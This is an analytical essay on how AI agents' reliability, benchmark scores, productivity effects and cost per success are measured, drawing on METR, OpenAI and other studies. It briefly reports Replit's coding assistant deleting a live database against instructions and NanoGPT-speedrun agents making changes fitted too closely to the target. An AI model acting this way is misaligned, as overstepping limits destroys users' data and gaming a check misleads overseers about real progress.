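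In Ord's constant-rate model, each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99%, divides the length of task an agent can complete by ten. If that length doubles every seven months, as it did in METR's first study, agents take about two years to reach the same task length at the higher reliability. If it doubles every 3.6 months, as Faisal reports for recent models, they take about one year.

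Nobody knows how long these high-reliability horizons are. For Opus 4.6, the constant-rate model gives a 99% horizon of ten minutes, but a logistic curve through METR's 50% and 80% estimates gives about 20 seconds. Ord points out that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic curve's, and that the data don't favour either. METR publishes no 99% figure because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

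The AI critic Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that there are no data at 95% or 99%. METR expects time horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at nearly the same pace. That is a reasonable guess about the speed of improvement, but it doesn't answer Marcus's point about what AI can do reliably now.

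Testing for high reliability also takes a lot of work. To show with 95% confidence that an agent succeeds at least 95% of the time, a tester needs about 59 independent successes in a row. To show 99.9% reliability, the tester needs about 3,000. The test itself must be nearly free of errors, and many tests are not. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier research had found mistakes in the other 24.

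### Whether people meet the same standard

People fail on long tasks too, so a fixed threshold may hold AI to a standard that nobody meets. By Ord's reading of METR's chart, METR's human testers succeeded only about half the time on 90-minute tasks, so GPT-5 had a longer 50% horizon than they did. On 12-hour tasks, the testers still succeeded more than 20% of the time, whereas a constant failure rate with a 90-minute half-life would predict less than 1%. A fairer measure might be the longest task on which an AI system is at least as reliable as a person.

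The usual reply is that METR's testers were poorly motivated. Kwa and colleagues paid them extra for speed or success, and counted giving up or running past eight hours as a failure. A contractor who gets stuck on a test may sensibly move on, whereas an employee responsible for the result would ask a colleague or try again the next day. The human curve also combines people of different ability, and Ord notes that this alone could make it fall more gradually.

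These doubts greatly affect any comparison of the two curves. The curves for Claude Opus 4.5 and for METR's testers are almost parallel, so a small change in either one can move the crossing point a long way. If the data are taken at face value, the curves cross at a task length of hundreds of thousands of years. If better-motivated people would succeed about twice as often on the longest tasks, the crossing point drops to 36 minutes.

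The objection is right in principle, even though METR's testers are a poor basis for comparison. An employer should compare an agent's error rate with that of the people who do the job now, counting only the mistakes their colleagues don't catch. Many firms can estimate that rate from their own records. Even at the same error rate, an agent may be riskier, because it can repeat one mistake in thousands of cases before anyone notices. Agents may also fail in ways that a careful employee would not. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

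### When a low success rate is enough

An agent that usually fails can still be practical if its work is easy to check. One with a 10% chance of success on each attempt needs ten attempts on average. This is not an obstacle in formal mathematics, because a computer rejects the failures automatically. Whether the attempts are worth their price is a separate question.

The check has to be accurate as well as cheap, and it must be stricter when the agent succeeds less often. Suppose an agent is right 10% of the time, and the check accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Of every 1,000 attempts, the check will accept 100 correct answers and 45 wrong ones, so nearly a third of the accepted answers will be wrong.

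Human review can serve the same purpose when it takes much less time than doing the work. Rabanser and colleagues think coding assistants spread widely despite their errors because programmers could approve or reject each suggestion before it took effect. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without supervision.

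Retrying also works only if another attempt has a real chance of succeeding and the failed attempts do no harm. GPT-5 failed every attempt at a third of METR's two-hour tasks, so more runs would probably have added little on those. An agent that writes twenty versions of a program in a sealed test environment can discard nineteen more easily than it could reverse nineteen wrong payments.

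## Why test scores can misstate usefulness at work

An agent that reliably completes benchmark tasks may still do poorly in a real job, because those tasks differ from the work firms do. Test designers prefer tasks that a computer can mark. They write out everything the agent needs to know, and they measure difficulty by timing people who have never seen the project. Some test items end up in training data. Work that a colleague would send back may also pass an automated check.

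### Tasks that a computer can mark

Automatic marking is cheap and consistent, but it works only where success has a fixed definition. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes several limits that METR's researchers acknowledged in their own test. A computer marks every task, and the agent never has to cooperate or compete with anyone. It seldom has to economise on a scarce resource, and few tasks carry a heavy penalty for a single mistake. Lee adds that in workplaces the goal often changes during a project, and people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good.

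Automatic marking also affects what models learn. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This is easiest when a computer can recognise success, so models tend to improve fastest on the kinds of task used in benchmarks. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, identifies a speed-up on three measures of AI progress, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warns that there may not have been the same acceleration on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

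A benchmark score can overstate what an AI agent can do in an office and still be a fair sign that agents are improving there. When Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks for "messiness", agents did worse on the messier ones but improved on them at a similar pace to the rest. Witkin goes too far in concluding that METR's benchmark gives almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace many office workers.

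### Missing context and people new to the project

An employee knows things that nobody writes down, such as why the code has an odd structure or which customer will complain if a report changes. A benchmark's instructions have to include all the necessary information, because otherwise nobody could do the task. This removes a part of the job that is often hard for an agent.

The people METR timed also lacked this background, so the tasks look longer than they would be for regular staff. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined how much uncertainty in the human times matters. METR treats each task's time as exactly known, although it may be based on a few attempts or an estimate. If the times were off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed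 attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that many people fail is harder than the successful times suggest.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time is three times too long, so is every model's horizon, and the rate of growth stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change that rate. For example, METR may have found stronger programmers for its harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

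Better timings are expensive. Lee notes that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one programmer on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Many experienced programmers would also have to take weeks away from their jobs to take part.

### Leaked and predictable test items

If a model has seen a test question in training, it may remember the answer. Suppose a fraction c of a benchmark's items have leaked and the model gets all of them right. If its true success rate is s, its score becomes

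s + c(1 − s)

With a true rate of 50% and a fifth of the items leaked, the score is 60%.

A developer can also raise a score without seeing any of the items. *How to game the METR plot* points out that an early version of METR's chart relied on only 14 tasks lasting a few hours. Public descriptions revealed the topics of the candidate tasks, many of which were cybersecurity contests. A company could have trained a model on similar contests and gained a longer time horizon with little improvement elsewhere. The essay doesn't show that anyone did this, and METR has since enlarged its set of tasks.

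### Work that passes the tests and fails the review

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, gives agents real faults from open-source software projects and runs the projects' own tests on the repairs. In March 2026 METR published a study in which four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project's code, reviewed 296 AI-written repairs. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the tests. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short summary of METR's work, attributes the rejections to poor code quality and broken conventions. If an agent scores 80% and maintainers reject half of its passing repairs, only 40% of its attempts are repairs the project would accept.

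Maintainers are also an imperfect standard. They approved only 68% of a sample of human repairs that the projects had accepted, and METR adjusted its estimate for this. The agents, which dated from 2024 and 2025, also had no chance to respond to criticism. Human contributors usually get comments and try again, so some of the rejected repairs would probably have been accepted after a round of revision.

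### METR's tests of judgement

In METR's update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues tried to cover more of this missing work by adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The exponential trend continued on tasks with checkable answers. Those tasks gave the week-long horizon for GPT-6 Astra and the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal reports.

Results were much weaker on tasks that required judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

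Models still improved at designing tests. METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. A design can presumably meet a minimum standard and still not be one a researcher would want to use. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Experts have to read each answer and may disagree about it, so progress can't be summarized by a measure as simple as a doubling time.

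### OpenAI's records of its own research

Records of real work avoid several of these problems, because nobody chose the tasks for a test. OpenAI reported on 18 November 2026 that its agents' success rates on research tasks had risen between March and October, from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

The rates varied greatly by type of work. The table's figures come from OpenAI's report and two press accounts of it, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Communication, analysis and research infrastructure are broad categories, and the other rows are specific kinds of task.

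| Type of work | Estimated success without help |
| --- | --- |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code to run finished models for users | 25% |

Agents did best at watching and explaining, and worst at building software that other people depend on. This is surprising at first, because benchmark scores have risen fastest in programming, and code for running models is fairly easy to test. The code is probably difficult to write because it has to fit into a large private system that the agent only partly understands. If so, missing context matters here at least as much as the lack of an automatic check.

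An agent can be useful even if it can't complete a task alone. An earlier OpenAI report, from September, also covered human help. People had to step in on more than half of the jobs that would take four to eight hours, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work Hours*. Yet Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 researchers in an internal poll would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer plus a model from 2024. Some of their colleagues complained of low-quality output that needed close review. Both views make sense if researchers can quickly discard a bad result and try again.

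### Nine minutes and sixteen minutes

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam uses these records to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading. According to Naam, agents doing real work at Google succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about nine minutes. At OpenAI the figure is 16 minutes, even after an upward adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faulty tools. Naam calculates that benchmark results would imply roughly six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long.

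Those expected horizons are extrapolations. Naam took scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of a model's ability, and assumed as a rule of thumb that every five extra points double the 80% horizon. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart that Naam reproduces is four hours, 15 times OpenAI's figure, for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from early 2026. OpenAI's researchers had newer models by October, so the true gap is probably more than 15-fold, but nobody has measured a 33-fold gap.

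The 80% threshold also has a large effect. If METR's logistic curve is fitted to OpenAI's two success rates for each month, with each range of task lengths placed at its midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours on a logarithmic scale), the horizons are:

| Month | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

This calculation is rough, especially at 80%, because neither success rate was above 46% and the curve has to extend far beyond the data. But it shows how two people can read the same records differently. The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's benchmark, while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Naam's finding that OpenAI's progress between June and October was far slower than forecast is about the 80% horizon.

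#### Impossible tasks

Some real requests are impossible, for instance because the data doesn't exist or the instructions contradict each other. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks. If 10% of requests are impossible, an agent must complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, even a perfect agent can't reach 80%, so it has no 80% horizon.

The same curve shows how much impossible tasks could lower the horizon at OpenAI. If 10% of the tasks in each range were impossible, the October horizon for the remaining tasks would be 26 minutes instead of 16, and if 20% were impossible, it would be 44 minutes. Almost half of all requests would have to be impossible for the horizon to reach four hours, which is hard to believe. Impossible tasks therefore explain part of the gap but not most of it.

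#### Task lengths

A more important difference is what a "one-hour task" means. OpenAI estimates the human work a task requires, and for an internal task the natural comparison is a colleague who knows the system. METR mostly uses times for newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on METR's own code. At those ratios, a task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes would take a newcomer between 80 minutes and almost five hours.

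Naam accepts that this effect could be as large as tenfold but replies that the gap is larger. On Naam's figures, a tenfold correction leaves a gap of about threefold at OpenAI and fourfold at Google. Gaps that small could come from errors in the estimated job lengths, since nobody timed a person doing the same jobs. But METR's ratio comes from a small comparison on one organisation's code, so it may not apply to OpenAI or Google.

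#### Changes in the work people delegate

Researchers choose which tasks to give an agent, and their choices change as the agents improve. Suppose that in March half the delegated tasks are easy, with a 40% success rate, and half are hard, with a 6% rate. The overall rate is 23%. By October the agents succeed twice as often on both kinds. With the same mix of tasks, the overall rate doubles to 46%. But if three quarters of the delegated tasks are now hard, it rises only to 29%, and most of the improvement doesn't show up in the overall rate.

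The bias can also make agents seem to improve more than they have. Researchers may learn which jobs agents are bad at and stop delegating them, which raises the success rate even if the agents haven't changed. OpenAI warns that changes in what staff delegate may explain part of its reported gains. To separate those changes from improvements in the models, the company would have to run old and new models on the same sample of real tasks.

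Naam's figures are a good guide for a manager, whose alternative to an agent is usually an employee who knows the work. They are weaker evidence that the benchmark trend is wrong. If the gap stays at a factor of 33, or about five doublings, real work would trail the benchmark by 18 to 20 months at METR's recent pace. Naam's argument that the delay is much longer requires the gap to keep growing. The evidence for that growth comes from one company over a few months, at the threshold most sensitive to impossible tasks. Comparable records from Anthropic would help, but in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

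### Complete projects and professional tasks

Software research is a small part of the economy. Two benchmarks from autumn 2025 cover a wider range of paid work, and their first results differed greatly.

The Remote Labor Index, by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animated videos, architectural drawings, data analysis and small games. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each AI agent received the same brief and files as the freelancer, and human judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept its work. Manus, the best agent at the October 2025 launch, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Common faults were poor quality, missing parts and files that would not open. The researchers kept nearly all the projects private to prevent leaks.

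OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compared the model's result with a human expert's without knowing which was which. In the first results, from September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

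GDPval and the Remote Labor Index measure different things. Most GDPval tasks result in a document, spreadsheet or presentation, and the instructions contain what the model needs. When OpenAI shortened the instructions so the model had to work out more of the context, it performed worse. Many Remote Labor Index projects combine sound, video or 3D design, and one missing part can make the whole delivery worthless.

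The tests also use different standards. Both versions in a comparison may need corrections, so an expert can prefer the model's work even if a client would not pay for it. An 83% win-or-tie rate is therefore not an 83% chance of usable work. The freelance test is closer to a buyer's decision, but it leaves out the revisions a client and freelancer would normally agree on. Its first result is also more than a year old, so it is a poor guide to what current agents can do with such projects.

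### Whether people work faster with AI

Most AI use at work still involves a person, so the most direct test of usefulness is whether people get more done with it. METR tested this in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers, who chose 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

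The developers' tasks took 19% longer with AI, though they had expected it to make them 24% faster and afterwards still believed it had made them about 20% faster. This is a strong reason to distrust people's impressions of their own productivity. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent time checking and correcting its code. They also knew their projects very well and held the work to high standards, so the AI was less useful to them both because it lacked context and because code that passes a test may not pass a review.

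That result is now out of date. METR began a second trial later in 2025, and its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up materially. The trial measured an 18% reduction in task time among developers who had returned from the first trial and a 4% reduction among new recruits, but neither result ruled out a slowdown.

METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part or withheld tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. For example, AI might make five of a developer's ten tasks twice as fast and not affect the rest. If the developer withholds the first five, the trial will show no benefit.

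Timing each task has another weakness now that developers run several agents at once. Suppose three tasks would take an hour each without AI. With agents, a developer runs all three together and finishes them in 90 minutes. Each task took 50% longer, but the developer did three hours' work in half the time. METR said the old design had become unreliable for both reasons.

In November 2026 METR reported a pilot study in which people worked 1.8 times faster with Claude Fable 5 than with Claude Opus 4.6. People have less reason to avoid a study that compares two models, because nobody has to give up AI. But the comparison doesn't show how much faster people work with either model than without AI. The pilot result is also too preliminary to treat 1.8 as a typical speedup, even for programmers.

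Working faster may also be worth less than it seems. In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked separately about speed (how much less time tasks take) and value (what a person's team or managers would find worthwhile). The two can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, which are often less important. The gain also applies only to the work that AI speeds up. If tasks that fill 40% of someone's week get done 1.8 times faster, the whole week's work gets done about 1.2 times faster.

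## What one successful result costs, compared with a person

Using AI to work faster can still be a poor bargain if the AI costs more than the saved time is worth. The figure to compare with a person's wage is the *cost per success*, the expected total spending, including checking, needed to get one correct result. This is more than the price of one attempt, because some attempts fail and someone has to find out which.

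### Dividing by the chance of success

The simplest version of this figure comes from Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*. Let C be the expected cost of one attempt and R the chance that it succeeds. A model then needs 1/R attempts on average, so

cost per success = C / R

A model that costs $2 per attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time costs $8 per correct answer. A model that never succeeds has an infinite cost per success.

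Erol and colleagues compared ten models from 2024 and early 2025 with human experts. They estimated the cost of an expert from typical pay and working times. An expert takes about 35 minutes to answer a graduate-level science question, which costs $58 at $100 an hour. An expert's answer to a question from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, costs up to $20. For each question, the researchers then chose the cheaper option, the model or the person.

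The average cost of a correct AIME answer fell from $20 to $2.03 when OpenAI's o3-mini was available. One attempt by o3-mini cost about two cents. Nearly all of the $2.03 must therefore be wages for people to answer the roughly one question in ten that the model never got right, so a cheaper model would have saved almost nothing. A model that could also solve those questions would have eliminated most of the cost.

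The formula assumes that every retry has the same chance of success. But agents often succeed every time at some tasks and never at others, so a firm should calculate the cost per success separately for each kind of job.

Higher accuracy can also make a correct answer more expensive. Erol and colleagues found that majority voting, which takes the most common of a model's three or four answers to the same question, didn't lower the cost per success on any of their six benchmarks. Having a model review and revise its own answer cut the cost by 25% on the graduate-level science questions and by 7% on one other benchmark, but made no difference on the other four. The models tested are now old, so the percentages may not hold, but a buyer still has to weigh each gain in accuracy against its price.

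### Checking, human fallback and hidden errors

At work, someone usually has to check the result as well. Suppose a person would do a job for $600. An agent's attempt costs $20, checking it costs $100, and half of the attempts succeed.

If the firm keeps retrying, it pays $120 per attempt and needs two attempts on average, so one success costs $240. If it hands the job to a person after the first failure, it pays $120 plus half of $600, or $420. In general, if an attempt costs a, a check costs c, a person costs h and the chance of success is p, the two arrangements cost

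retrying: (a + c) / p

falling back on a person: a + c + (1 − p)h

Retrying and falling back on a person are both cheaper than using the person alone if p is greater than (a + c)/h, which is 20% here. Retrying is cheaper than falling back, but only if a second attempt has a real chance of succeeding. If the agent always fails on the same half of the jobs, trying twice before calling in a person raises the cost from $420 to $480.

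Most of the $240 pays for checking. Halving the agent's price would save $20 per success, while halving the cost of a check would save $100. A firm in this position therefore gains more from work that is easy to check than from cheaper tokens.

Errors that get past the check add to the cost. If 5% of the AI results that the firm accepts contain a mistake that later costs $10,000, the expected cost of each accepted result rises by $500. Under the fallback arrangement, the increase is $250 per job, because the agent produces only half of the final results.

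| Arrangement | Cost if the check catches every error | Cost if 5% of accepted AI results hide a $10,000 error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person alone | $600 | $600 |
| Agent, with retries | $240 | $740 |
| Agent, then a person if it fails | $420 | $670 |

The person is now the cheapest option, but only because the example assumes that people never make this mistake. If 2% of the person's results contained the same hidden error, the person would cost $800 and the agent would again be cheaper. With these numbers, the agent is cheaper as long as its rate of hidden errors is less than 3.6 percentage points above the person's.

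A better check can also make the agent competitive with a person. If spending $200 on each check instead of $100 cut hidden errors from 5% to 1%, the total cost with retries would fall from $740 to $540. Nobody knows the rate of hidden errors in advance, so a firm has to estimate it by auditing a sample of results it has already accepted.

Some AI researchers already count these human costs. According to METR's review of ways to measure agents, OpenAI combined a model's win rate on GDPval, its test of professional tasks, with the time and cost of model runs, expert review and human rework.

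### Success at different budgets

The chance of success usually depends on how much the user spends. DeepMind's programming system AlphaCode solved almost none of its problems with one attempt each, over 15% with a thousand attempts and over 30% with a million, according to research that METR quotes. A curve of performance against spending shows this relationship, which a single score leaves out.

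McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured such curves at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. They ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. The limit for each attempt was between 5 million and 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark, and the model could submit an answer many times. The table compares the results with those at the token budgets other evaluators typically use.

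| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget, in tokens | Larger budget, in tokens | Average gain, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks on a computer's command line | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
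| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems. On a separate set of cybersecurity tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. Software engineering gained little, partly because its typical budgets were already large. But HealthBench also gained almost nothing, even though its typical budget was tiny, so there is no general rule for how much a larger budget helps.

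McFadyen and colleagues also found that newer models could solve more tasks and solved them more consistently, but that savings in tokens were uneven. Because newer models make better use of large budgets, a test with a small fixed budget may miss a growing part of what they can do.

These curves overstate the success a buyer would see. The researchers counted an attempt as a success if any of its submitted answers was right, even if the model later replaced that answer with a wrong one. On most benchmarks, success rates were lower when only the first or last answer counted. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission added 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was correct, but only 9 when it didn't. In a real job, someone has to pay for the checks that provide this feedback.

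The most accurate setting is also not always the cheapest per success. Suppose doubling the spending on each attempt from $20 to $40 raises the success rate from 40% to 50%. If checking the results costs nothing, the cost per success rises from $50 to $80. If each attempt also needs a $100 check, the cost per success falls from $300 to $280, because the firm checks fewer failed attempts for each success.

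### Ord's hourly cost

METR's time horizons rise quickly from one frontier model to the next, but they don't include the cost of running the models. Ord examined those costs in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025). If agents can do tasks three times as long each year and the cost of running them on those tasks also triples, the agents stay as competitive with people as before. If the cost grows faster, the best agents become less competitive even as they become more capable. Ord compares that outcome to Formula 1 racing, which shows what cars can do but not what is practical.

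Ord defines an agent's *hourly cost* as the cost of running it on a task at its 50% time horizon, divided by the time a person would take to do the task. If an agent uses $60 of tokens on a task that would take a person two hours, its hourly cost is $30, no matter how fast the agent works.

Ord derived these figures from a chart that METR published with its GPT-5 results. METR's total spending on its tests couldn't supply them, because METR wants to find the best performance a model can reach and so keeps spending until well after the model has stopped improving. The chart plots the length of task each agent can do against the money spent on the task. Both axes are logarithmic, so all points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1.

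For each agent, Ord drew the line that just touches its curve. They touch at the *sweet spot*, the budget at which the agent's hourly cost is lowest. Below that budget, spending 10% more lets the agent do tasks more than 10% longer, and above it the gain is less than 10%. The *saturation point* comes at a higher budget, where spending 10% more adds only 1% to task length, a threshold Ord acknowledges is somewhat arbitrary.

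At the task lengths where they were most cost-effective, the agents cost from $0.40 an hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to $40 an hour (o3), compared with $120 an hour for a human software engineer. They cost far more near the limits of their ability. Grok 4 cost $13 an hour where its performance levelled off. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. The most expensive was o3, at $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks.

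These are costs per attempt, and at the 50% horizon half of the attempts fail. One attempt by o3 at a 90-minute task cost about $525. Even if every retry had a 50% chance of succeeding, a success would cost about $1,050 on average, compared with $180 for the engineer.

Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He inferred that METR's trend depends partly on unsustainable growth in spending, and that practical use of agents will fall further and further behind the trend.

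Ord acknowledged weaknesses in the data. The chart covered few models, and he didn't plot hourly cost against release date or calculate a trend line. Some curves jump at the end because the model didn't submit its answer until its budget had nearly run out, so it's hard to tell where they flatten. The most serious problem is that the prices for OpenAI's models seem to have been estimates based on an older model, o1, and may be several times too high. All the figures that reach or exceed the human wage come from those models. A later METR chart, which used tokens instead of dollars, showed OpenAI's models closer to the others.

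Grok 4 also doesn't fit a simple rising trend, since it was one of the newest models on the chart and shared the lowest hourly cost. Ord's analysis is good evidence that the hardest tasks an agent can do cost much more per hour than its easier ones, but weaker evidence that each generation of agents costs more per hour than the last, because that also depends on how token prices change.

### Cheaper than a person, or unable to do the task

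*Expenditure on Agents*, an April paper by a METR researcher (Cunningham, 2026), describes a different pattern. Agents generally either do a task more cheaply than people or can't do it at all. If so, there are relatively few tasks where an agent would succeed but cost more than a person.

Ord's figures partly fit this pattern. GPT-5's hourly cost reached the engineer's wage only on two-hour tasks, close to its 50% horizon. It was much cheaper on short tasks and usually failed on longer ones. The two agents that tried to write research papers for CRUX also fit the pattern, since they failed with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

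The results of McFadyen and colleagues fit less well, because success was still rising at the largest budgets on the cybersecurity tasks and, for most of the newer models, on FrontierMath. We can't tell from token counts alone whether the extra successes cost more than a person would.

Cunningham also concludes that spending on agents is a poor guide to their value. Suppose a firm keeps adding to its agent budget until the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar of value. Let E be its total spending on agents and V(E) the value it gets from them. The *elasticity* of V, which is roughly the percentage gain in value from 1% more spending, is

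ε = V′(E) × E / V

At the firm's chosen budget, V′(E) = 1, so ε = E/V. The faster the returns diminish, the lower ε is, and the more value the firm gets per dollar spent.

For example, say 10% more spending would add 1% to the value of a firm's agents and 5% to the value of its staff. The agents are then worth ten times their cost, and the staff twice theirs. If the firm spends $1 million on each, the agents account for half of the budget and five sixths of the value. Like Cunningham's, this calculation counts the value of agents and staff separately, which is unrealistic when staff spend much of their time directing agents. It still explains how agents could matter a lot to a firm that spends little on them.

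### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026 Cunningham and three colleagues at METR proposed a measure based on this pattern. An agent's *expenditure horizon* is the budget above which a person improves a result more than the agent would for the same money. The measure is better suited to work with a continuous score, such as making a program faster, than to work graded pass or fail.

The researchers tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight processors. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. They publish each record with its code, which provides a long history of human effort for comparison.

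To estimate the cost of that effort, METR interviewed two leading contributors, who had spent about 140 hours on six records that together cut training time by 9.8%. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record, then raised the model's estimates by 58% because they were lower than the contributors' own. This gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% reduction in training time. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded up to $2,500.

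Six models then tried to improve on a record from March 2026, each with up to $10,000 and five days. The money covered both the model and the processors for its experiments. METR later repeated the measurements, because training times vary by chance and an agent can mistake a lucky run for progress. The apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 gained the most, about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1%.

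The contest's maintainer reviewed the two models' changes and would have accepted about 70% of them. The best was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the training data loader, which it arrived at by timing each step. But the maintainer described most of the work as fiddling with settings. He rejected some changes as too closely fitted to the target, such as ending training as soon as the model met the standard. The acceptable changes accounted for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's.

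A horizon of $3,300 doesn't mean that the agent saves $3,300. Suppose an agent achieves a 1% gain for $500 and then needs another $2,500 to reach 1.2%, for a total of $3,000. A person would charge the same for 1.2%, so the expenditure horizon is $3,000. But the best plan is to stop the agent after $500, when it has done work a person would have charged $2,500 for, which saves $2,000.

The firm also can't repeat this saving by starting a second agent. METR compares the agents to apple pickers who can reach only the low branches. The first agent does most of the work it is capable of, which leaves little for another like it.

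#### How far to trust the figures

The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of what people cost. METR recalculated them with a lower and a higher figure:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If people cost $1,000 per 1% instead of $2,500, Opus 4.8's horizon falls by more than 95% and GPT-5.5 moves ahead. The agents made cheap gains early and then improved slowly, so a small change in the human line can move the crossing point a long way. The $14,400 figure is also above the $10,000 limit on each run, and is presumably based on the assumption that the agent would have gained nothing more.

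The human estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out background thinking and the published research that contributors used. A higher figure would lengthen the agents' horizons. The comparison also counts the cost of the agents' experiments but not the people's. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of most agents' costs, because METR gave them constant access to 32 processors. The two contributors each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on processors for all their records. METR doubts that cheaper experiments would change the horizons much, because the agents had largely stopped improving by then.

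Training data could bias the results the other way. In separate runs that started from an older record, METR found that the models already knew about later improvements. METR believes this was not the case in the main test, but it couldn't tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic had trained their models on the contest itself.

The contest also suits this method unusually well because it has a single score, steady progress and a cheap way to check each result, while much other research has none of these. The method compares an agent alone with a person alone, so it leaves out people who work with agents. If agents eventually beat people at every budget, the two curves will never cross and the expenditure horizon will be undefined.

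Given those limits, the test suggests that the horizons of mid-2026 models were worth one or two human contributions, whereas METR values all the human work on the contest at about $250,000. This result fits Cunningham's pattern, in which agents are cheap up to a point and then make little further progress.

### What researchers spend and would give up

Another way to judge whether agents are worth their cost is to look at how much people use them. By mid-August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the list prices outside customers pay, according to OpenAI (2026). OpenAI put the October figure at $2,400 in its November report.

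| Daily use per researcher, at list prices | Mid-August 2026 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median | Over $600 | $1,500 | $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | Over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

Infobae reports that in October, OpenAI's agents ran for 5.7 working days per researcher every day, 11 times as much as in May. A working day here is eight hours of continuous running.

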